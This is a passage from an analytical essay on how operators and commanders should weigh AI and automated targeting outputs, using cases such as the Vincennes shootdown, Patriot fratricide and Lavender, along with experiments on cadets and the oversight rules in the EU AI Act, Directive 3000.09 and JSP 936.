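On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers and missiles and can track many aircraft at once. Aegis could not tell what type of aircraft it was tracking. It gave the crew measurements, and they had to decide what these meant. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the ship's recordings with what the crew had reported:

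| | What the evidence showed | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing, and above 13,000 feet when the ship fired | Falling fast |
| Identification signal | Mode III, with a single stray Mode II reading | Mode II, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Route | Inside a 20-mile-wide air corridor, 3 or 4 miles from its centre | Leaving its route for an attack position |

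Modes are types of coded reply that an aircraft sends in response to an identification signal from a ship or ground station. The stray Mode II reply probably came from another aircraft, possibly a military one on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the joint civilian and military airfield where the airliner took off. The operator had set his equipment to listen at the distance of the airfield, and this setting did not follow the airliner as it flew away. He announced that the aircraft was an F-14, and only one officer suggested that it could be a commercial flight.

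The mistake about altitude is stranger, because a petty officer kept calling out that the aircraft was descending, and was shouting by the end, although his own console would have shown it climbing. Two medical specialists suggested that stress had led to "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced that an attack is under way perceives what they would expect to see in one. Three other crew members also believed the aircraft was descending, but they may have got the idea from him.

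The ship's senior air-defence officer passed these reports to the captain without checking the console in front of him. He later said that he had relied on people he had worked with and thought reliable, and that he "had no reason to doubt them." The captain, who was directing a gun battle with small boats, relied in turn on this officer. He usually left the consoles to the operators because he thought they were better trained to read them. The commanders' shared large screens could not show current altitude.

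Writers disagree about what kind of failure this was. Wood quotes a description of it as "overconfidence in the abilities of the system" combined with a poor interface. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, call it algorithm aversion and say that Aegis correctly identified the airliner but the crew rejected its answer. The inquiry contradicts their account, because Aegis could not identify an aircraft as an airliner. Simple overconfidence in the system does not fit either, because the crew gave too much weight to one stray signal, ignored a correct altitude reading, and trusted one another most.

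The inquiry largely supports Wood's view that the cause was poor teamwork and not opacity, since the crew didn't need to understand an algorithm to see that a number was rising. But the case also shows that familiarity is not enough. The air-defence officer was fully qualified, had served on the ship for five years and had practised in that role. The captain had good reasons to trust him, and the officer had good reasons to trust his colleagues, yet none of them compared the report with the display.

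A record of ordinary exercises would probably not have revealed this weakness. A more useful exercise would have included a false report from a trusted colleague, so that the navy could count how many officers checked it. Understanding how the system worked could have helped with the identification, because anyone who knew that the listening distance stayed fixed had a reason to adjust it and query the aircraft again.

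Neither would necessarily have saved the airliner. The captain had less than a minute to decide once the aircraft came within about ten miles. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that the altitude reports probably did not settle the matter, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked and this one had not answered any warnings. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. He issued a letter of censure to the air-defence officer, which the Secretary of Defense withdrew on Crowe's advice.

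Crowe first told the public that the plane was diving and outside its normal corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Without the recordings, investigators would have had only the crew's account and might have scored the decision as correct given the facts.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Defense Department, reported that the system had classified one aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars and the other as a ballistic missile. Unlike on the Vincennes, where the crew was wrong about altitude although the display was correct, the system itself was wrong in these cases and the crews did not stop it.

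Opacity is a more plausible part of the explanation in this case. According to MIT Technology Review, the control station displays the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen. An operator who sees a missile icon has little to suggest that the object might be an aircraft. But the board focused more on how the army used the system. Patriot ran largely automatically, and the army trained its operators to trust the software. This made sense for a heavy missile attack, when people might be too slow to approve each shot, but was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft.

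Whether the results look good or bad depends on what one counts:

- Patriot engaged all nine of the ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The board judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably successful.
- Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, so Patriot shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,500.
- Two of the 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft. This is the 18% that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

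A commander who looked only at the missile engagements would have seen nine successes in nine attempts, but a record that short is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 28%. Mistakes that endangered friendly aircraft would have been harder to detect in ordinary flights. If each flight carried a 1 in 20,500 risk of such a mistake, testers would have needed about 61,500 flights for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

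Instructors can make the same mistake occur often in a simulator. They could show crews friendly aircraft that the software has labelled as missiles, mix them with real missiles, and score how many of each the crews shoot at. Patriot crews seem to have had little practice of this kind. John Hawley, a psychologist and former air-defence officer, first worked with Patriot in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars*, published by the Washington think tank CNAS in 2017, he writes that crews drilled in routine procedures but were poorly prepared for the system's misclassifications. According to an army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers who controlled Patriot's fire had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied".

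Some explanatory understanding would also have been useful, and it did not require knowledge of Patriot's code. Friendly aircraft were supposed to identify themselves by answering a coded signal, but the equipment performed very badly. The problem had already shown up in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. If 1% of friendly aircraft failed to answer and enemy missiles never answered, then with 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, roughly the board's ratio, there would be 40 silent friendly aircraft for each silent missile. A crew that knew this would treat silence as weak evidence of an attack and look harder at the object's speed and path.

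The board recommended giving operators more control over what a battery does, and changing the software, displays and training to match. More control would help only if operators could recognise the software's mistakes without letting real missiles through.

### What is known about Lavender

Analysts using Lavender, the Israeli system that ranks people as possible threats, accept or reject its judgement about a person, much as Patriot crews had to accept or reject a label for an object in the sky. Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (+972 Magazine, 2024) describes the system's use in Gaza, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. At that rate, one analyst could review all 37,000 in about 26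 eight-hour days.

Abraham's sources also described the check that led the army to rely on Lavender. Staff examined a random sample of several hundred people the system had marked, and judged it right about their links to Hamas in 90% of cases. The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

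Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, also doubt that analysts decided within seconds. They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept. If so, a careful analyst who followed the rules might have approved many of the same people as a careless one. Anyone judging the analysts would therefore need to know what level of confidence their commanders required.

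If the sources are right about the sample, sampling error was not its main weakness. A 90% result from a sample of 300 people would have a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 93%. But a 10% error rate among 37,000 people would mean 3,700 mistakes. The figure also measures the software's accuracy, not the analysts', and an analyst who checked only that the target was a man would correct only the errors that involved women.

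A supervisor could test the analysts by planting wrong names, much as airports plant fictional threats, but would need to know the status of those people for certain.

### Why nobody may learn the answer

Both air-defence mistakes came to light because other people knew who was in the aircraft. An airline knows when a scheduled flight is missing, and an air force knows when one of its planes has not returned. Nobody keeps an equally reliable list of who belongs to an armed group. If a strike kills a man whom an analyst took for a fighter, it may also kill the people who knew him best and destroy his phone, papers and home, so investigators may never learn whether he was a fighter.

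Weapons found beside a man killed in a strike would be some evidence that he was a fighter, but their absence would not show that he was a civilian. His relatives, his neighbours and the army that killed him may all have reasons to describe him as one or the other. Investigators may also look only at strikes that attract complaints or publicity, which are not a fair sample of an analyst's decisions.

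Analysts' rejections are even harder to score. If an analyst removes a real fighter from the list, the army may never learn of the mistake. An airport can test its screeners by adding a fictional gun to an X-ray image, but an army cannot easily create a realistic fictional person with years of phone calls, friends and changes of address.

Reviewers can recheck the intelligence, as Abraham's sources say they did with the sample, but they may repeat the system's mistakes. Suppose Lavender is wrong about 20% of the people it marks because it misreads their phone records. If the reviewers use the same records and notice only half of these errors, they will report an accuracy of 90%. A larger sample would not help, because the reviewers would still miss half the errors. They would need evidence the system had not used, such as the testimony of captured fighters who did not know whom it had marked.

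Reports about more recent operations mostly concern speed. According to Kahn and colleagues, US Central Command made extensive use of the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and helps identify targets, in the 2026 war against Iran. Senior commanders reportedly received in minutes information that used to take hours or days, and American forces attacked thousands of targets in a short time. Before that war, an American army corps had used Maven to do with 20 people work that had taken more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. None of these figures measures how many targets were correctly identified. If individual errors are hard to trace, approving targets faster will leave more errors untraced.

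### Cadets who received AI advice

Real strikes produce so few scores that researchers have tested military personnel on invented cases. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy by the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each cadet judged ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. Cadets answered once alone and usually again after advice from an AI system or a human analyst. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

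In the easier rounds, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages include trials where the advice was right. When the researchers looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. Another possible reason is that the cadets were much better at the task, scoring 77% in practice while the public scored 52%, which is close to chance. People who can't tell the aircraft apart have good reason to follow advice. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The public also took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets.

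The study offers little support for judging individuals by their general knowledge of AI. A score that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience of AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice. Practice scores did not predict this either, though a longer test might have.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. This figure is probably misleading. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, and they report 516 such trials for the cadets. But the cadets should have had about 524 easier rounds with AI advice of any kind:

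236 cadets × 5 easier rounds × 4/9 with AI advice ≈ 524

Since the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted the first answer in only about half of these cases. The 45% therefore seems to include many people whose first answer was right and who had no reason to switch.

Another result is more directly relevant to performance records. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often for advisers described as extensively tested as for those described as still in testing (8.5% compared with 4.6%), and it made little difference whether the adviser was a human or an AI. The public hardly responded to these descriptions. The cadets' response was sensible, but it could not improve their scores because the advisers described as extensively tested were no more accurate than the others in this experiment.

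In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Australian researchers Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues found that AI advice, right or wrong, made no statistically significant difference to whether officer cadets chose correctly between shooting and holding fire. The 81 cadets played gunners protecting a patrol. Each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached, and decided whether to shoot. The rules allowed them to shoot only if they had positively identified hostile intent. The advice appeared on some of the clips as labels like those an object-recognition program would add.

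Dobos and colleagues think the cadets relied on what they saw rather than on the labels, partly because the instructions had warned them that the labels could be wrong. In one set of clips, the stranger carried either a rifle or a camera. If the researchers used a standard logistic model, the published estimates imply that in the clearer version of these clips the cadets chose correctly about 93% of the time with the rifle but only 29% with the camera. They apparently shot most of the people with cameras, so accurate labels could have prevented many mistakes if the cadets had used them.

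The experiment was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. If cadets would otherwise have been right half the time on the same clips, correct labels could have changed their accuracy to anything from about 40% to 60%. The result is a reason to doubt that people always follow AI labels, but it does not show that labels are useless.

### Approving more strikes

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) was the largest of these studies and the closest to real targeting. Researchers built a detailed replica of a military targeting system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, which Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage, and adding explanations reduced the aversion and led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the system's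 advice. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* contains a plan for what appears to be the same research, in which participants assess intelligence about targets from either an AI system or human analysts.

This and the claim that analysts approved Lavender's targets in 20 seconds could both be true, though they seem to conflict. Participants in an experiment know that someone is studying their decisions, and they do not have thousands of names waiting or a commander asking for more targets. People checking faces relied more on an algorithm when they had to hurry, and analysts might do the same. Kahn and colleagues add that an army could instruct its staff, through its procedures, to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. An experiment on individual bias would not detect the effect of such procedures.

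It would also be a mistake to assume that less aversion means better judgement. Suppose a system nominates 100 targets, of which 70 are correct and 30 are mistakes. Before officers see explanations, they approve half of each. Afterwards they approve 70 targets, which could happen in two very different ways:

| | Correct targets approved | Mistaken targets approved | Share of approved strikes that are mistakes |
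|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 35 | 15 | 30% |
| With explanations, judgement no better | 49 | 21 | 30% |
| With explanations, judgement better | 63 | 7 | 10% |

Aversion falls by the same amount in both cases, but officers approve six more mistaken strikes than before in the first case and eight fewer in the second. A researcher who knows only the approval rate cannot tell these cases apart. The first case is a concern because explanations in civilian experiments have often made people more willing to accept wrong advice as well as right advice. More thoughtful evaluations would be an improvement only if they helped officers reject the mistaken targets.

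Rejecting more strikes does not necessarily show better judgement either. An officer who rejected all 100 nominations would approve no mistaken strikes but would miss 70 correct targets, some of which might be about to attack. Officers may also be reluctant to strike near civilians for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. An officer might agree that a building is a command post but refuse to bomb it because families live next door. Researchers should therefore ask officers separately whether they believe the identification and whether they would approve the strike.

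None of these experiments tested experienced analysts on a system they used every day, so they are not a fair test of Wood's handlers. An army could run a fair test by building cases from old intelligence about people whose status it later established from independent evidence, including some who turned out to be civilians. It could give the same cases to experienced analysts and to newcomers, with and without explanations, and count how many nominations of civilians and of others each group approved. People whose status became clear may differ from those whose status is still unknown, so even a good score may not apply to the rest. The test should also run at the pace of real operations, because an analyst who catches most mistakes in ten minutes may catch very few in 20 seconds.

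## What law and responsibility require of an operator

An analyst's high score on such a test would give a commander good evidence that the next identification is right. But the commander also has to decide whether to attack, and may later have to justify that decision to a superior or a court. Some lawyers doubt that anyone can do this without knowing why the system chose the target. If they are right, even a perfect performance record would not be enough.

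### Reasonable judgement in war

Three rules of the law of armed conflict matter most here. The rule of distinction allows attackers to target only combatants, military objectives, and civilians while they are taking a direct part in the fighting. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. The rule of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify targets and limit harm to civilians.

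Several countries, including the UK, have declared that anyone judging a commander's decision under these rules must go by the information reasonably available at the time. A commander can therefore kill civilians by mistake without breaking the law, and can break the law even if the attack happens to hit a lawful target.

Scott Sullivan, a professor at the US Military Academy, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) that commanders need explainable AI to follow all three rules. He thinks AI can help most with distinction, because a system that searches huge amounts of data may recognise enemy forces more accurately than people do. But when civilians may be taking part in the fighting, a US naval handbook tells combatants to make an honest determination from all the relevant facts available, and Sullivan doubts that a commander can do so without knowing what a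 system's output is based on.

Proportionality is even harder to judge, because a target's value changes as the war goes on. Germany has said that military advantage cannot be calculated in the abstract. If a system weighs that advantage against expected civilian harm and the commander cannot see how, the commander has lost control of a judgement that the law leaves to people. On precautions, Sullivan argues that a commander can hardly verify a target without knowing what information made it a target and how the system weighed that information.

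A commander can, however, have the information without knowing how the system weighed it. Suppose software marks a house as a command post because of radio signals and frequent visits by couriers. The commander can listen to the recordings, watch the video and ask whether a doctor's house would look the same. A bare score of 0.93 would give the commander nothing to check, and a description of the model would not help much. The rules on distinction and precautions therefore support showing commanders the evidence more than they support explaining the model. Sullivan's point about proportionality is a stronger argument for explaining the model, although an army could also address it by leaving the proportionality judgment to people.

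William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, asks in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) whether good test results alone could be enough. He worries that a system may reach right answers for the wrong reasons and later apply the same logic with disastrous results. A radar classifier, for example, might recognise a vehicle by the ground around it. He leaves the question open, but expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and set a threshold for each use. On his scale from zero to ten, a decision to use nuclear weapons might need a ten, and most other uses of force a high score.

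Boothby also thinks commanders can assume that the systems their state issues to them are lawful, as long as they use them within the limits set by the state's legal review. This moves much of the burden of understanding to testers and lawyers. Testers would have to try each system on the kinds of data and tasks it will be used for in the field, and check that it warns the operator when something has gone wrong. Boothby says they must also have a complete list of the factors that can make it fail, but no one can promise that such a list is complete for a complex system.

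He accepts that people also make mistakes, but argues that others can understand and learn from a person's mistakes, whereas nobody may ever find out what went wrong inside an AI system. The difference is smaller than he suggests, because people often give false reasons for their own decisions.

### A commander and a record of 95%

Suppose a commander approves a strike on a man because the operator and the system have together been right 95% of the time. Whether this is reasonable depends first on what the figure counts. If 95% of the people they named were fighters, the chance of a mistake about this man is about one in twenty. But the figure might mean that they judged 95% of everyone they examined correctly. Suppose 5% of those people were fighters, and the pair were right about 95% of the fighters and 95% of the civilians:

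- fighters they named: 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75% of everyone examined
- civilians they named: 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75% of everyone examined

Half the people they named would then be civilians.

No treaty sets an acceptable chance of error. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of victims of war, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but does not define how much doubt counts.

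Even the more favourable 95% is an average. The pair might have been right about 882 of the 900 people they named in open country but only 68 of the 100 they named in towns, or 95% overall. If this man is in a town and the commander has the separate figures, approving the strike means accepting a risk of almost one in three that the pair are wrong about him. Relying on the average would then be unreasonable, because the commander has better information.

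The law also requires commanders to take precautions. If ten more minutes of drone video would probably reveal any mistake about the target, and waiting would have no downside, the commander has to wait, however good the performance record is. A commander who skips this check breaks the rule even if the target turns out to be a fighter.

Proportionality raises a different problem, because the record covers only who the man is, and an attack on him could also harm neighbours who are at home. An army can check its forecasts of civilian harm against what happened, at least where investigators can reach the site. But no later event can show how many civilian deaths an attack would justify. The commander would have to make that judgment even if the pair had identified 10,000 people without a mistake.

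An explanation cannot replace the record either. If an operator explained every nomination fluently but was right only 60% of the time, a commander who knew this could not reasonably rely on the explanations. The best answer to Boothby's question is therefore a limited yes. Test results can justify relying on an identification when conditions are like those of the tests and no further check is feasible, but they cannot justify the attack as a whole.

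### Oversight under the EU AI Act

Civilian operators work under different rules. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include face recognition that identifies people at a distance. These duties do not apply directly to airport baggage detectors, which come under aviation-security law.

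Article 4 of the EU AI Act, as adopted, requires organisations to take measures to give staff who work with AI sufficient "AI literacy". The European Commission proposed in 2025 to replace this duty with encouragement, so employers should check the current text.

Article 14 more specifically requires designers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. This is close to what Ben knows about his detector, and the article does not require anyone to follow the calculations. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An employer could use scores to prove competence, but the article does not require them, so an employer could still rely on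 the untested assumptions that Green criticised in other oversight policies.

Article 14 also requires at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to verify a biometric identification separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities on the ground that the rule would be disproportionate, so the rule may not apply where a false match could do the most harm.

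How much the second person helps depends on whether the two decide independently. In Howard and colleagues' experiment, people who saw a "same person" label accepted 25% of false matches and 72% of true ones. If two such people both had to agree, and decided independently, the rates would be

- false matches accepted: 0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 6%
- true matches accepted: 0.72 × 0.72 ≈ 52%

If the second person copied the first, the rates would stay at 25% and 72%. Real pairs would probably fall somewhere in between, because some faces mislead almost everyone. The rule can prevent false arrests, but it also loses some true matches. It works without anyone measuring the two people's ability or explaining the software to them.

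Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

### American and British military rules

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapons to undergo realistic testing and to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Trained operators must be able to readily understand the weapon, see its status and switch its functions on and off. The people who authorise or operate it must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war (Garamone, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, 2023).

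Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, object that the directive does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They are largely right. The directive applies to functions in weapon systems, including pointing out possible targets to an operator, so it covers a missile battery that labels objects on its own screen. A separate program that sends an analyst a list of names is not a weapon system, so the directive does not cover it, even if every name leads to a strike.

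The directive may soon change. The January 2023 version was still the latest in March 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In June, presidential memorandum NSPM-11 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year (CSIS, *Defining Autonomy*). The deadline fell in early September, but officials were still revising the directive when the Romanian newspaper Adevărul summarised a Washington Post report on talks held that month (*SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*).

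According to a summary of the memorandum in Small Wars Journal (2026), commanders at every level remain personally accountable, but the obligations it refers to appear to concern censorship, ideological bias and unauthorised surveillance, not mistakes about targets. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee has approved text that would set criteria for testing weapons and create a repository of failures and near misses. Such a repository could show which failures operators had any chance of catching.

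Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a revision of the military's targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, envisages systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

Wood (2026) notes in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that a 2025 United Nations draft on autonomous weapons required their effects to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for using them. The draft thus required both good performance and understanding. In September 2026 American and Russian diplomats had "predictable" and "reliable" removed, along with a provision for a person to check certain targets identified by AI, according to Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*. In *'A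 moral red line'?*, Rabechault and Zamora quote specialists who complain that the talks are too narrow because they leave out the software that generates targets. One asks what supervision would ensure that operators use their own judgement rather than rubber-stamp recommendations.

The UK's main guidance, JSP 936, was published in November 2024 and covers AI in defence generally. *What does “trust” mean in relation to AI systems?*, a training card produced with the government's defence laboratory, summarises its requirements. Staff must be suitably qualified and experienced, so that they understand how a system behaves and what its limits are. Designers must make systems transparent and explainable, and the ministry must keep assessing them throughout their use. Employers can easily record experience, but it did not predict which passport staff did well or which radiologists benefited from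 AI.

| Rule | Duty | Ground for trust |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Staff have sufficient AI literacy | Understanding |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Overseers can understand limits and interpret output | Understanding |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Overseers can override or stop the system | Neither |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Two people verify a biometric match | Neither |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Overseers have competence, training and authority | Either could show competence, but neither gives authority |
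| Directive 3000.09 | Weapons go through realistic testing | Measured performance, mainly of the weapon |
| Directive 3000.09 | Trained operators can readily understand the weapon | Understanding |
| Directive 3000.09 | People use appropriate judgement and care | Neither is enough alone |
| JSP 936 | Staff know the system's behaviour and limits | Understanding |
| JSP 936 | The ministry keeps assessing the system | Measured performance of the system |

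None of these duties requires an organisation to score individual operators. An analyst who recommends people for attack could meet every military duty in the table without taking a test, whereas a baggage screener in the EU has to keep passing tests to stay in the job.

### Operators who take the blame

An operator can be held responsible for a mistake without having the means to prevent it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for the failure of a system over which they had little control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and its makers.

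*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as an example. An indicator on the control panel showed that the controls had sent a valve the signal to close. Operators took it to mean that the valve was closed, but it had stuck open. The Patriot crews, whom the army had trained to trust the software, could be in a similar position. The petty officer on the Vincennes is a less clear case, because his display was correct.

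Wood nevertheless wants handlers to answer for what their systems do. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, he argues that people can remain in control of a weapon after they can no longer stop it. His example is an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A soldier who knows this can keep it away from building sites, or send it out at night when farmers are unlikely to be in the fields. If it still destroys a bulldozer, the soldier is responsible because they knowingly took that risk. Wood calls such a weapon "will-extending" because it carries out a decision a person has already made.

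He contrasts it with "will-offloading" systems, which lead people to hand their decisions to a machine. His typical example is decision-support software. An analyst who receives a recommendation first and defers to it is no longer really deciding, even if nothing happens until the analyst presses a button. On this view, a weapon that fires without supervision can be under better human control than a program that only gives advice.

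Wood considers the objection that a senior officer sets the parameters of a targeting program much as the soldier sets those of the weapon. He replies that the soldier has to think through the whole attack beforehand, whereas the analyst starts from the program's answer. This difference is real, but it depends on how people use the software. An analyst could judge the evidence before seeing the recommendation, or accept recommendations only in conditions where tests have shown them to be reliable. Wood acknowledges that design and training can reduce offloading to decision-support systems.

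A supervisor can also detect offloading from an analyst's holding rate, which is zero for someone who always defers to the machine. Wood would say that such a person is not exercising judgement, however good their results. Someone who cared only about results might be content to let the machine decide. The law of armed conflict gives a commander reason to side with Wood on proportionality, because it requires somebody to make that judgement rather than pass on the machine's.

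A handler's responsibility depends on what they could have known and done. It is fair to blame a handler for sending the anti-tank weapon into a busy building site, but not for a software fault that no test had revealed, or for following an order to use the weapon after warning that it was unsafe. Wood's plan to involve handlers in training and repairs would give them more of the knowledge they need to accept responsibility, but they would also need the authority to refuse.

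*The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives an example of responsibility without direct control. Pilots of the US Navy's F/A-18 keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch, because the computer sets the right angle and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The pilot has to monitor the launch and remains responsible. But if the computer failed while the pilot was following the manual, blaming the pilot for not steering would be a clear case of a moral crumple zone.

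Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to name one person accountable for each attack that involves AI-generated targets, and to require operators to review every target carefully. This would make it harder for everyone to blame the software, but the reviewers would need enough time. American forces attacked as many as 1,000 targets a day in Iran, according to a specialist quoted by Rabechault and Zamora. At ten minutes each, reviewing 1,000 targets once would take about 167 hours, which is an eight-hour shift for 21 people. If an army named a single officer and provided no reviewers, that officer would be a crumple zone, blamed for errors that one person had no time to catch.

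### Trust in the whole organisation

These conditions are mostly outside an operator's control, which is why some writers think trust should cover the whole organisation. Balis and O'Neill list five things people need to trust when an army uses AI: the purpose of using it, the data, the way the system processes the data, the output, and the organisation around it. They describe the five as multiplicative, so no trust in one means no trust overall. If each were 0.9 on a scale from zero to one, the product would be 0.59. They don't say how to measure these values, but the idea explains why a brilliant analyst cannot make up for corrupt data or a commander who demands more targets than anyone can check.

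Balis and O'Neill consider organisational trust the hardest kind to build, and perhaps the most important. An AI system may fail in ways outside its supervisor's expertise, so other parts of the organisation have to catch the error. The commander Boothby describes, who relies on the state's legal review, already depends on this kind of trust. Kahn adds that testing, doctrine and training give armies unusual control over the people who use their systems, and that armies may be able to manage AI better than companies can.

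Additional Protocol I makes a state responsible for everything members of its armed forces do. Individuals generally commit a war crime only if they act intentionally or, in some courts' view, recklessly. A state can therefore be liable for an operator's careless mistake even if the operator has not committed a war crime.

Trust in an organisation is not enough to decide whom it should put on duty. An airport may have excellent procedures and still employ a screener who misses knives. Such trust can also become an excuse, because when everyone shares responsibility, each person can blame someone else. Suppose Anna passes a bag with a knife in it the day after an update made the detector worse. If the airport logged the software version, the detector's output, her decision and the time she had, investigators could tell whether she ignored a correct alarm or never received one. If the log held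 only her name and the decision, she would probably take the blame.
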